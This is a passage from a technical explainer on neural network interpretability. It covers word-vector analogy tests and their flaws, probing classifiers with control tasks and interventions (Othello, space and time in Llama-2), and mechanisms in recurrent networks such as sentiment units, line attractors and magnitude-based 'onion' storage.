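Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, tested that idea on a recurrent language model trained on 320 million words of broadcast news. They took the word vectors from the model's input weights, not its hidden states. Each of the 82,000 words in the vocabulary has its own column of weights, which the network adds into the hidden state whenever the word appears, so a word has the same vector in every context.

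To answer "a is to b as c is to what?", they scaled all vectors to length 1, computed

y = b − a + c

and chose the word whose vector had the highest cosine with y. For "man is to woman as king is to what?", this is woman − man + king. The king and queen example made the paper famous, but the main test was about grammar. It had 8,000 questions such as "see is to saw as return is to what?", with 1,000 for each of eight relations.

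The best vectors, which combined several networks and had 1,600 entries, gave the right word for 39.6% of the questions overall, with 62.2% for verbs, 29.2% for nouns and 23.9% for adjectives. Random guessing would be right far less than 1% of the time. Latent semantic analysis, an older technique based on word counts, reached at most 16.5% with the same training text. A second test used the vectors to rank word pairs by how well they fit a relation of meaning, such as the one between "clothing" and "shirt". The correlation with the reference ranking was 0.275, higher than the best earlier system's 0.230 but still weak.

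### King, queen and the excluded words

One weakness of the method is that the search for the nearest word normally leaves out the three words in the question. *Word2Vec* (Church, 2016) gives figures for the king example, from word2vec vectors trained on Google News, that let us see the effect of this exclusion. The cosine of a candidate with y is its similarity to "king", plus its similarity to "woman", minus its similarity to "man", all divided by the length of y. That length is the same for every candidate, so the sums alone determine the ranking.

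| Candidate | Similarity to king | Similarity to woman | Similarity to man | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| queen | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| monarch | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.70 |
| princess | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| kings | 0.71 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.59 |

With the question words excluded, "queen" ranks first. The offset (woman − man) contributes to this, because "kings" would rank first by similarity to "king" alone. But most of the 0.80 comes from "queen" already being close to "king".

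If "king" is also allowed as an answer, its sum is 1 (its similarity to itself), plus its similarity to "woman", minus its similarity to "man". "Queen" can have a higher sum only if "king" is more similar to "man" than to "woman" by over 0.20, which it is not. Huber (2019) explains in a blog post that the nearest word to king − man + woman is "king", with "queen" second.

The nearest word is usually one of the words in the question. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, tried the method on the Google test, by then the standard set of 19,544 questions. When he allowed all words as answers, the nearest word was the third word of the question ("king" in the example) in 93% of cases and the second ("woman") in another 5%.

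Linzen also measured accuracy without the offset. With the question words excluded as answers, the full method averaged 60%, while choosing the nearest neighbour of the third word averaged 24%. For plurals, the nearest neighbour was correct 70% of the time, because a plural such as "bananas" is usually close to its singular. Moving in the direction *opposite* to the offset still gave the right plural 45% of the time. The full method was more accurate than these alternatives in every category, so the offset carries some information, but we can't tell how much from the raw score alone.

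Another warning sign was that accuracy fell when the questions were reversed. If a single step leads from a city to its state, the same step backwards should lead from the state to the city. Accuracy on US cities fell from 69% to 17%, which is understandable because a state has many cities. But it also fell from 90% to 53% on a set of well-known capitals, where each country has only one.

The exclusion rule also distorted research on social bias. "Man is to doctor as woman is to nurse" circulated as evidence that word vectors contain stereotypes. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2020), in *Fair Is Better than Sensational*, pointed out that the standard program could not have returned "doctor", because "doctor" was in the question. When they removed the restriction, "he is to doctor as she is to what?" gave "doctor". They accept that word vectors contain human biases but doubt that analogies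 are a good way to measure them.

### A broader set of relations

The Google test also covers a narrow and rather favourable selection of relations. Two of its five semantic categories both match capitals with countries, and together they contain 57% of the semantic questions. Church noticed that every word in the test occurs in at least two positions, and wrote a program that exploited such repetitions to score 98.7%. On 190 analogies adapted from the SAT, a US college entrance exam, word2vec's first answer was right 1% of the time.

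*Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* (Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka, 2016) introduced a larger and more balanced collection, the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS). It has 99,200 questions on 40 relations, with 50 word pairs per relation. Ten relations concern inflection ("student" and "students"), ten concern word formation ("happy" and "unhappy"), ten are dictionary relations such as synonyms and opposites, and ten concern facts about the world.

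The steep drop in analogy scores mentioned earlier was for GloVe, a popular method of making word vectors from co-occurrence counts. Gladkova and colleagues trained their own GloVe vectors on about five billion words, and these scored 80.4% on the Google test and 28.5% on BATS.

Accuracy varied widely around the average, depending on the relation. With a second set of vectors, also made from word counts, it was 77% for questions on capitals and 71% for those on regular plurals. It was 25% for male and female pairs like "actor" and "actress", the relation in the famous example, and zero for animals and their shelters ("fox" and "den").

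The distance between word vectors explains part of this. Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, found that accuracy on BATS fell steadily as the correct answer lay further from the third word of the analogy. "Man" and "woman" occur near many of the same verbs, such as "sit", "sleep" and "drink". "Happy" and "happiness" are different parts of speech and occur near different words, so their vectors are further apart.

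### Are the offsets really parallel?

These criticisms left open whether the vectors lacked the relations or the test was bad at detecting them. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, distinguished between these possibilities by examining the offsets directly.

A little algebra shows why the unrestricted test is so hard to pass. Let d be the correct answer. For vectors of length 1, d beats the third word c only if

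(b − a)·(d − c) > 1 − c·d

The right-hand side is half the squared length of d − c. If the two offsets are equally long, the inequality holds only when the cosine of the angle between them exceeds ½, which means an angle of less than 60 degrees. Fournier and colleagues found much lower cosines in word2vec vectors, averaging about 0.30 for inflection and less for every other type of relation. The average for random word pairs was zero, so 0.30 is a real regularity, though far too weak to pass the unrestricted test.

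Even parallel offsets can be misleading, because countries occupy one part of the space and capitals another. Any step from a country to a capital therefore goes in roughly the same direction, including the step from France to Beijing. Fournier and colleagues controlled for this by shuffling the pairs within each relation. Their pairing score is the probability that two offsets between correctly matched words are more parallel than two offsets between shuffled pairs, with 0.5 meaning no difference. The table gives their results for word2vec on BATS.

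| Type of relation | Accuracy, question words excluded | Accuracy, all words allowed | Average cosine, true pairs | Average cosine, shuffled pairs | Pairing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 69% | 10% | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.85 |
| Word formation | 16% | 0.5% | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| Facts about the world | 20% | 20% | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| Dictionary relations | 6% | 0.6% | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.54 |

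For inflection, the regularity is clear. For facts about the world, nearly all the parallelism remains after the shuffling, so on average the vectors separate the two categories much better than they match individual members across them. Accuracy on these facts doesn't fall when all words are allowed as answers, probably because some BATS questions already contain their answer. For example, if snow is to white as sugar is to what, the answer is "white", which the usual rule excludes because it appears in the question.

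I put more weight on these pairing scores than on any of the accuracy figures. They are evidence of a consistent direction for grammatical changes such as singular to plural, but only a weak one for most semantic relations.

### Arrangement without use

The positions of word vectors and the offsets between them are good evidence that words share statistics, and they capture degrees of similarity that a yes-or-no test would miss. They cannot show that any computation depends on this arrangement, because the arrangement can exist where nothing uses it. Gladkova and colleagues tested count-based vectors, which were made by compressing a table of word counts and were never used by a network. These vectors did well and badly on the same relations as GloVe.

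Mikolov and colleagues did the arithmetic on their recurrent model's word vectors after training; the model never subtracts "man" from "king" as it reads a sentence. Elman's evidence is somewhat stronger, since his network had to make its predictions from the hidden states that he clustered. But two states could be far apart in his clustering tree and still produce the same prediction, if they differ only in directions that don't affect the output.

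Analogy scores are also a poor measure of what a modern model can do. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2025) compared eleven sources of word vectors on BATS. Vectors from two large commercial models, ADA and PaLM, scored highest, but word2vec and GloVe often beat open-source language models that are far more capable with text.

Some researchers still use offsets. *[b] = [d]* (2026) applies the analogy test to speech models, where adding the offset from the sound "t" to the sound "d" moves the vector for "p" towards "b". For most questions about concepts, though, researchers now use probes, interventions and sparse autoencoders. Many interventions still add an offset much like the one between "man" and "woman", but they add it to a network while it runs. Trained classifiers can also find relations that the offset method misses. Rogers and colleagues cite an early case in which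 a trained method did this with the same word vectors.

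## Reading concepts out of vectors with trained classifiers

To train a probe, the kind of small classifier mentioned earlier, a researcher freezes the network, runs it on labelled inputs and saves the vector that one layer computes for each. The probe then trains on those vectors and labels, while the network's own weights stay the same. The most common kind, a linear probe, computes

ŷ = g(w·h + b)

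Here h is the embedding vector, w is a list of weights as long as h, and b is a constant. The function g turns the score into a prediction. For a yes-or-no property, g is usually σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which gives a probability. For a quantity such as a year, g leaves the score unchanged.

Suppose a layer has only two entries and we want to know whether it records past tense. Training starts with w = (0, 0) and b = 0, so every word gets a probability of 0.5. It then goes through the training words repeatedly, adding a small multiple of (y − ŷ)h to w and of (y − ŷ) to b, where y is 1 for past-tense words and 0 for others. These updates move w in the direction of the vector for "walked" and away from the direction of the vector for "walk". Say that w ends up at (4, −1) and b at −1.5.

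| Word | Role | Vector h | Score | Probability of past tense | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| walked | training | (0.8, 0.3) | 1.4 | 0.80 | yes |
| sang | training | (0.6, −0.1) | 1.0 | 0.73 | yes |
| walk | training | (0.1, 0.4) | −1.5 | 0.18 | yes |
| sings | training | (−0.2, 0.2) | −2.5 | 0.08 | yes |
| ate | test | (0.7, 0.4) | 0.9 | 0.71 | yes |
| ran | test | (0.5, 0.2) | 0.3 | 0.57 | yes |
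| jumps | test | (0.4, 0.6) | −0.5 | 0.38 | yes |
| sees | test | (0.5, 0.1) | 0.4 | 0.60 | no |

Only the test words count, so this probe scores 75%, compared with 50% for guessing. Its weight vector w is a candidate concept direction for past tense.

### A running total in a recurrent network

A recurrent network has a hidden state after every input, so a probe can follow a quantity through a computation. *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure* (Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema, 2017) did this with networks that solve nested sums such as (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)). The networks were GRUs with 15 entries in the hidden state. They read numbers, signs and brackets one at a time and learned only from the final answer.

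There are at least two ways to solve such a sum from left to right. The *recursive* strategy works out each bracket separately, so it sets aside the 5 and its minus sign, solves the bracket, and then subtracts the result from 5. The *cumulative* strategy updates one running total at every number and otherwise stores only which signs apply. Because of the minus sign before the outer bracket, it subtracts 2 and adds 3.

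| After reading | Recursive value | Cumulative value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | −1 | 6 |
| 7 | 6 | −1 |
| the last bracket | −1 | −1 |

Both strategies give the right answer, so the network's answers can't show which one it follows. Hupkes and colleagues trained linear probes, which they called diagnostic classifiers, to predict each strategy's value from the hidden state at every step of their best network. On 5,000 sums with nine numbers each, predictions of the cumulative values had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual values, compared with only 0.52 for the recursive values. Another probe predicted whether the network was currently adding or subtracting, with 98–100% accuracy on sums of up to five numbers and 93% on sums of nine.

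The network matched the cumulative strategy imperfectly. The cumulative probe did badly on sums whose brackets all close at the end, such as (5 − (2 + (3 − 1))), although these should be the easiest for a cumulative strategy. The values it read also changed smoothly from step to step, whereas under the strategy they should jump. Hupkes and colleagues concluded that the network approximates the cumulative strategy. I think that is fair, but the method only compares strategies that researchers have thought of, so a third strategy with similar running values would also have correlated well.

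### Othello: black and white, or mine and yours

The Othello experiment mentioned earlier began as evidence against linear representation. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves does not directly show the current colour of each disc.

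Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The network received only the names of the squares played, such as "A4", and had to predict a legal next move. In new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained copy. Memorization can't explain this, because a network trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves did almost as well (0.02%).

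The researchers then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. The linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, only slightly better than linear probes on the untrained network, which were wrong 27–29% of the time. Non-linear probes, small networks with one hidden layer, got the error below 2%. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

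In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same network and changed the labels from black and white to "mine" (the player about to move) and "yours", as described earlier.

| Method | Labels | Accuracy, earliest layer | Accuracy, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | black, white, empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
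| Non-linear probe | black, white, empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear probe | mine, yours, empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

Always guessing the most common state for that square and turn scores 61.8%.

The choice of labels can determine whether a linear probe succeeds. Let m be +1 for a disc belonging to the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black when m and t are equal, so the pairs (m, t) are (1, 1) and (−1, −1) for black, and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) for white. The two points for each colour have their midpoint at (0, 0), so no flat boundary can separate the colours. A network can therefore store both m and t as directions even though a linear probe for colour fails. A non-linear probe can combine the two. The linear probe's 75% accuracy is also no better than a simple baseline, because about 53% of squares are empty on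 average, and recognizing those while guessing the colour of the rest at random would score about 76%.

The legal moves depend only on which discs belong to the player about to move ("mine") and which belong to the opponent ("yours"), so it makes sense for the network to track this. To check that the network relies on this record, Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" direction for one square to the vector at every layer, as if the disc there had changed owner. They then took the network's N most probable moves, where N was the number of legal moves on the altered board, and counted both the illegal moves included and the legal ones missed. The intervention reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

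This is some of the strongest evidence for a concept direction, but the board representation does not fully explain how the network predicts legal moves. Late in the game, the network often computes the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the full board becomes readable. Nanda and colleagues suspect that it also has simpler shortcuts for nearly full boards.

Other studies have found the same pattern. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports 90.8–99.5% accuracy in classifying squares as "mine" or "yours", and the method worked even on a one-layer network. Yuan and Søgaard repeated the experiment with seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025). They used an unsupervised method to match the models' vectors to the board with up to 99% accuracy, and found that the models had learned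 similar board features.

### Maps and calendars in language models

Othello has exact rules and only 60 possible moves. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for something comparable in Llama-2, a family of ordinary language models. They fed it the names of places, people, works and events, and saved the vector at the last word piece of each name. With these vectors as the rows of a table A, and the true coordinates or dates in Y, they chose the weights W that minimize

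‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The second term penalizes large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorize its training examples. The table gives R² on new names for the largest model. An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than always predicting the average.

| What the probe predicts | Linear probe | Non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide | 0.911 | 0.926 |
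| Location of places in the US | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| Location of places in New York City | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Year of death of historical figures | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Release date of songs, films and books | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Date of news headlines | 0.746 | 0.739 |

Non-linear probes were hardly better than linear ones and sometimes worse. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as strong evidence that place and time are represented linearly, or are at least linearly readable. The weaker claim is safer, because Karkada and colleagues proved that a weighted sum can recover a year or a latitude even when the vectors lie along a curve.

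Another problem, which Gurnee and Tegmark raised themselves, is that a probe could predict latitude quite well even if the model had no map, only a separate direction for each country. The probe could give the France direction a weight of 46, the Kenya direction 0 and the Norway direction 62. The geography would then be in the probe, which would have learned it from the labels.

Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving out one country at a time when training the probe. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted positions lay closer to its true location than its own predicted position did. Random guessing would score 0.5. On the world map, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the probe had never seen the country. The probe typically put the unseen country in the right direction relative to the others, but in the wrong position. Leaving out a century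 of history barely changed the error (0.115 to 0.119), while leaving out a borough of New York raised it from 0.262 to 0.433, close to guessing. They call the result weak evidence that the model itself learned the features. A direction for each continent or region could also produce this result.

Barez and colleagues recommend simple probes wherever possible, but the choice of target also matters. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) returns to the same data and, instead of fixing the target in advance, searches for the functions of year or location that a linear probe can predict best. In Llama 2-7b, this method found many such functions, including some that roughly pick out single decades or US states. Year and latitude are therefore just two of many features a linear probe can read, and the vectors for different years lie along a curve that bends through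 several dimensions.

In *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models*, Radouane, Moreno and Tamine (2026) moved from the positions of single places to relations between two places. They used pairs of local districts in Britain and asked whether one was north of, close to or within the other. Linear probes could read these relations from most of the Llama and Qwen models and still worked on new regions, but they did worse on Mistral models. The models' own answers were less reliable. When asked a question and its opposite, such as whether one place is east of another and whether it is west of it, the models often got at least one wrong.

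### Has the probe learned the task itself?

With enough training examples, a powerful probe can learn almost any task from vectors that preserve the input. Its accuracy then reflects its own ability to learn the task rather than what the network has computed. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this risk and tested it on ELMo, a recurrent language model that processes sentences in both directions.

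The real task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the *control task*, they gave every distinct word a random label from the same set and kept it wherever the word occurred. "Dog" might always count as a preposition. There is no rule to discover, so a probe can succeed only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. They defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

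| Vectors | Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, first layer | linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, first layer | non-linear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| ELMo, first layer | non-linear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| ELMo, second layer | linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Untrained recurrent network | linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

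The large non-linear probe scored 0.1 points higher than the linear one on the real task, but it could also memorize nearly all the random labels. On a harder task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, a non-linear probe did slightly better with random rules (93.0%) than with the real ones (92.3%).

The most worrying result is in the last row, where a probe reached 96.3% accuracy on a network that took ELMo's trained word vectors as input but had random weights of its own. A word's identity is usually enough to predict its part of speech. Judged by accuracy alone, ELMo's second layer seems to add almost nothing to this, but its higher selectivity suggests that the probe there relies less on the identity of individual words.

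*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions an assumption behind selectivity, that success on a control task comes from the probe alone. Its probing method scored 74.48% on the control task and so looked unselective, although the paper's other tests suggested that the method learned very little by itself. Success on a control task also depends on how easily the vectors reveal which word is which, as the differences between ELMo's layers show. And a high control score shows only that a probe could have memorized the answers, not that it did. I would still want to see a control score next to any accuracy figure for a non-linear probe. Where there are no repeated words to relabel, leaving whole groups out of the training data, as Gurnee and Tegmark did with countries, guards against much the same problem.

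### Readable but unused

Even a perfectly selective probe can detect a feature that the network does not use. For example, the verdict of the toy review reader from earlier might depend only on the projection of the final state onto (2/3, −1/3, 2/3), while mentioning wine adds (1, 0, −1) to that state. A probe could learn to detect wine, but the dot product of the two vectors is 2/3 − 2/3 = 0, so mentioning wine would not affect the verdict.

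In Modell's experiments with Llama 2-7b, a probe reads the release year of a song, film or book at the last word of its title. The year becomes easier to read through the first half of the model's 32 layers and then stays about equally readable. Modell added vectors for other years at that position and checked whether the model then gave a date within two years of the target. This worked best around layers 8 and 14. From layer 20 onwards it had no effect, although a probe could still read the year there. By then, the model had probably already copied the date to later words in the prompt and no longer used the copy at the title's last word.

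One way to test for use is to remove what the probe found. Barez and colleagues describe a method called amnesic probing, which subtracts from h its component along the probe's direction w:

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

For "ran" in the first example, this turns (0.5, 0.2) into about (0.08, 0.31). Every word gets the same score, −1.5, after this subtraction, so the probe can no longer distinguish the tenses. The researcher then continues running the network from h̃. If the network gets worse at a task that requires tense, that is evidence that it uses the feature, although the subtraction may have damaged other features too. If its performance doesn't change, the network may have a second copy of the feature elsewhere.

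Adding a direction to a model's vectors can show that the model uses it, as it did for Othello. In *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026) studied a vision model trained to tell individual gorillas apart without labels for sex or age. Linear probes could read both from pictures of gorillas that were not used to train the model or the probes. The best score was 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the researchers added the sex direction to a picture's vectors, the model's closest match often changed from a gorilla of one sex to a gorilla of the other, so the model does use this direction. It is less certain what the direction stands for, because in some pictures of nursing mothers, part of the evidence for "female" came from the infant.

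## Experiments on recurrent networks

Recurrent networks are well suited to testing whether a network uses a feature, because the state they carry from step to step holds everything they retain from earlier inputs. If a researcher alters that state halfway through a text, the network has to compute the rest of its output from the altered state. A transformer has no such bottleneck, since it can use the vectors of all earlier words at every step.

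### One unit for sentiment

Radford and colleagues trained their character-predicting network for about a month on more than 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network was a variant of the LSTM, which carries two lists of numbers from step to step, the hidden state and the cell state. They used the final cell state as the vector for a text and fitted a linear probe for sentiment, with a penalty that pushes most of the probe's weights to zero. On film reviews from IMDB, the final values of one unit formed two separate peaks, one for negative reviews and one for positive ones. A threshold on this unit classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly. A probe using all 4,096 units did only slightly better, at 92.88%.

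A single unit is a special case of a concept direction, with a weight of 1 on one entry and 0 on the rest. Radford and colleagues suggest that the LSTM's gates, which act on each entry separately, may make features more likely to line up with single units.

They also had the network write reviews while holding the unit at 1 or at −1. At 1, it produced lines such as "Best hammock ever!", and at −1, "A waste of time and money." Some samples at −1 still contain praise ("Great little item"), and the researchers didn't measure how often the sentiment came out as intended. Even so, changing one number out of 4,096 visibly changed what the network wrote, which is evidence that the network uses that number.

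Later evidence contradicts another of Radford and colleagues' conclusions, that this unit holds almost all of the network's information about sentiment. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, retrained the probe with and without the unit.

| Units available to the probe | Accuracy, single sentences from film reviews | Accuracy, full IMDB reviews |
|---|---|---|
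| All 4,096 | 91.76% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87% | 91.77% |
| Only the sentiment unit | 88.52% | 91.46% |

On the single sentences, most random sets of 100 units also predict sentiment better than the sentiment unit does. Sentiment information is therefore spread widely through the state, and the unit is just an unusually convenient place to read it. Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit only from the probe's input, so we can't tell from their result whether the network could still write coherent praise without it.

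They found another problem by adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of every test sentence. The accuracy of the probe that used all units fell from 91.76% to 52.17%. On the much longer IMDB reviews, adding one word made little difference, but adding ten lowered accuracy to 50.30%. The final state apparently depends heavily on the most recent text, and Radford and colleagues had described the unit as tracking *local* sentiment. It may therefore be more accurate to label the feature "the last few words were positive" than "positive opinion".

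### Units for singular and plural

Grammatical number is easier to test than sentiment because there is a definite right answer. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb must agree with "keys", even though "cabinet" is nearer. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) studied how an LSTM retains the subject's number until it reaches the verb. They switched off the units one at a time and tested the network's choice of verb. Two units were largely responsible for long-distance agreement, one for singular subjects and one for plural subjects. Because this test removes a unit from the running network, it provides evidence about whether the network uses that unit, unlike the deletion test for sentiment.

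The network must also store and apply the number at the right times. Lakretz and colleagues found that the two number units are partly controlled by other units, which track the structure of the sentence. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) describes one of these syntax units, whose activity tracked the span from the main subject to its verb across various sentence constructions. In this mechanism, one feature determines how long the network keeps another.

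### The line attractor

Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained recurrent networks to classify reviews, which had to accumulate evidence over a whole review. Individual units seemed impossible to interpret, so the researchers studied how the entire hidden state moved. In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variation in the state, whereas the variation in an untrained copy was spread over many more.

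The researchers then searched for *fixed points*, states h* that hardly change when the network receives an input of zeros:

h* ≈ f(h*, 0)

They found about 500 resting points in each network, lying along a nearly straight line that pointed in the same direction as the readout weights. When they started the network from a random state and gave it no input, it settled near one of these points within a few steps. Such a set of resting points is called a *line attractor*. The network's state can rest anywhere along the line, so its position can store a number.

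To see how words move the state, let Δh be its deviation from a nearby fixed point. For small deviations, the update is approximately

Δhₜ = J Δhₜ₋₁ + K xₜ

where J and K are tables of numbers computed from the network's weights. Along certain directions, called eigenvectors, J simply multiplies a deviation by a number λ, so after k words a fraction λᵏ of it remains. The average Yelp review has about 175 words. With λ = 0.999, 84% of a deviation would survive that long, but with λ = 0.95 only about 0.01% would. In the Yelp network, deviations along the slowest direction lasted on the order of 1,000 words. Those along the next two lasted about 100, and the rest faded faster.

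The slowest direction pointed along the line of fixed points, so a word's lasting effect is a push along that line. The dot product of K xₜ with another vector, ℓ, which may not point along the line, gives the size and sign of the push. The sign matched the word's sentiment, as expected from the movements described earlier.

If "delicious" pushes the state by 2, "slow" by −1 and neutral words by 0, then "delicious food but slow service" and "slow service but delicious food" both end at 1. The mechanism essentially counts positive and negative words and ignores their order. It can't explain how a network would handle "not bad". However, not much accuracy depends on such cases. A simple classifier that ignores word order scored 93.37% on Yelp, compared with 95.84% for the best recurrent network. On IMDB it scored 88.53%, slightly more than any of the recurrent networks.

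The same mechanism appeared in nearly all combinations of four network types and three sets of reviews. This evidence is stronger than a probe's accuracy because it comes from the network's own update rule and traces a word's effect through to the output. The simplified update is still an approximation, with an error of about 10% per step. When the researchers ran it in place of the LSTM for a whole review, the errors built up and accuracy was much lower.

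### Swapping parts of a hidden state

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues give a counterexample to the idea that features are directions, though sentiment, grammatical number and the running totals in the previous section all fit it. They trained GRUs to read a sequence of up to nine symbols, drawn at random from a set of 30, and then repeat it. The networks' hidden states had between 48 and 1,024 entries. The smallest networks repeated 95% of new sequences perfectly, those with 64 entries 97%, and the larger ones nearly all.

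When the network finishes reading, a single hidden state has to contain every symbol and its position. If the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis holds, each position should have its own set of directions, or *subspace*, that encodes the symbol at that position.

The researchers tested this by swapping subspaces between two sequences. Suppose the network has read "x d y c" in one run and "b p a q" in another. If we replace the parts of the first hidden state that record positions 1 and 3 with the same parts of the second, the network should repeat "b d a c". The subspaces need not line up with individual units, so the method first learns a rotation R of the whole space and assigns each rotated entry to one position or to none. The altered state is

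h′ = Rᵀ[m ⊙ Rh₂ + (1 − m) ⊙ Rh₁]

where h₁ and h₂ are the two hidden states, ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and m is a list with a 1 for every entry to be swapped and a 0 for the rest. Rᵀ undoes the rotation. The network's own weights stay fixed throughout.

Csordás and colleagues then tried a variant in which each subspace records a pair of neighbouring symbols. Their third intervention, explained below, assigns each position a magnitude. The table gives the success rates.

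| Intervention | 48 entries | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap subspaces for single symbols | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Swap subspaces for pairs of symbols | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Change a symbol at its position's magnitude | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The largest networks behave as the linear hypothesis predicts. The smallest networks solve the task almost as well, but neither kind of subspace swap works on them.

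### Storage by magnitude

A GRU updates its hidden state by mixing old and new content:

hₜ = (1 − zₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + zₜ ⊙ uₜ

The list uₜ holds new content, which the network computes from the current symbol and the previous state. The list zₜ is a gate, with one value between 0 and 1 for each entry of the state. If an entry's gate value is 0.2, its new value is 80% old content and 20% new content. If the gate value is 0, the entry does not change.

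In the networks with 1,024 entries, the gates of different entries closed sharply at different times, so each symbol could be stored in entries that later symbols didn't change. In the networks with 64 entries, all the gates closed gradually and together, so each symbol was stored across the whole state, at a smaller scale than the symbol before it.

An example with a two-entry state and two symbols, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), shows how this can work. Assume that the new content is the symbol's vector and that the gates equal 1 for the first symbol and 0.2 for the second. After the network reads "AB", the state is 0.8 × (1, 0) + 0.2 × (0, 1) = (0.8, 0.2). To repeat the sequence, the network outputs the symbol with the larger entry, which is A. It then receives A as its next input and subtracts 0.8 × A from the state. This leaves (0, 0.2), so the next output is B.

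| Sequence | State after reading | First output | State after subtraction | Second output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | (1, 0) | A | (0.2, 0) | A |
| AB | (0.8, 0.2) | A | (0, 0.2) | B |
| BA | (0.2, 0.8) | B | (0.2, 0) | A |
| BB | (0, 1) | B | (0, 0.2) | B |

Csordás and colleagues call these *onion representations*, because the network has to peel off the outer layer to reach the next one. The four states lie on a single line in the order BB, BA, AB, AA. The first symbol is easy to read, but only because it outweighs the second. The second symbol alternates along the line, so no threshold can identify it.

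We turn "AB" into "AA" by adding 0.2 × (A − B) = (0.2, −0.2) to the state, and into "BB" by adding 0.8 × (B − A) = (−0.8, 0.8). Both edits move the state along the same line, and their size determines which position changes, so no subspace swap could change one position without changing the other.

The third intervention in the results table generalizes this edit. To replace a symbol at position j, it adds

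s ⊙ (new symbol's vector − old symbol's vector), with s = gγʲ + βj + b

The researchers fitted the symbol vectors and the lists g, γ, β and b to the frozen network. The important part is γʲ, which shrinks exponentially with position. When they removed the exponential part, the success rate was only 21%.

For longer sequences, each symbol must outweigh all the later ones combined, even if those are all the same. The researchers built a simplified network in which each symbol enters at 0.4 times the scale of the previous one. The later symbols then add up to less than 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + … ≈ 0.67 of the current one, so the current one always outweighs them. The ninth symbol has a scale of only about 0.0007, so numerical precision limits how long a sequence can be. All five trained copies of the network repeated the test sequences perfectly.

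### How strong is the counterexample?

To check whether the swapping method works on small networks, the researchers trained GRUs that do not receive their own outputs while repeating the sequence, and so can't peel off layers. The GRUs with 64 entries stored pairs of symbols in subspaces, and swapping these succeeded 95% of the time. The method can therefore find subspaces in a small network when they exist.

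The magnitude intervention has the opposite weakness. It succeeded 94% of the time even on the networks with 1,024 entries, which demonstrably have a separate subspace for each position. The researchers suspect that it can imitate sharply closing gates by giving each entry its own rate of decay. Its success alone therefore doesn't prove that the small networks store positions by magnitude, but the failed swaps, the gradually closing gates and the results of several probes also support that conclusion.

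Those probes had to recover the sequence from the 64-entry final state of a GRU. A linear probe was 1% accurate and an ordinary non-linear probe only 4%. A probe designed to remove one symbol at a time reached 97%. A researcher who had tried only standard probes might have concluded that the state didn't contain the sequence, even after following the earlier advice to try a non-linear probe when a linear one fails.

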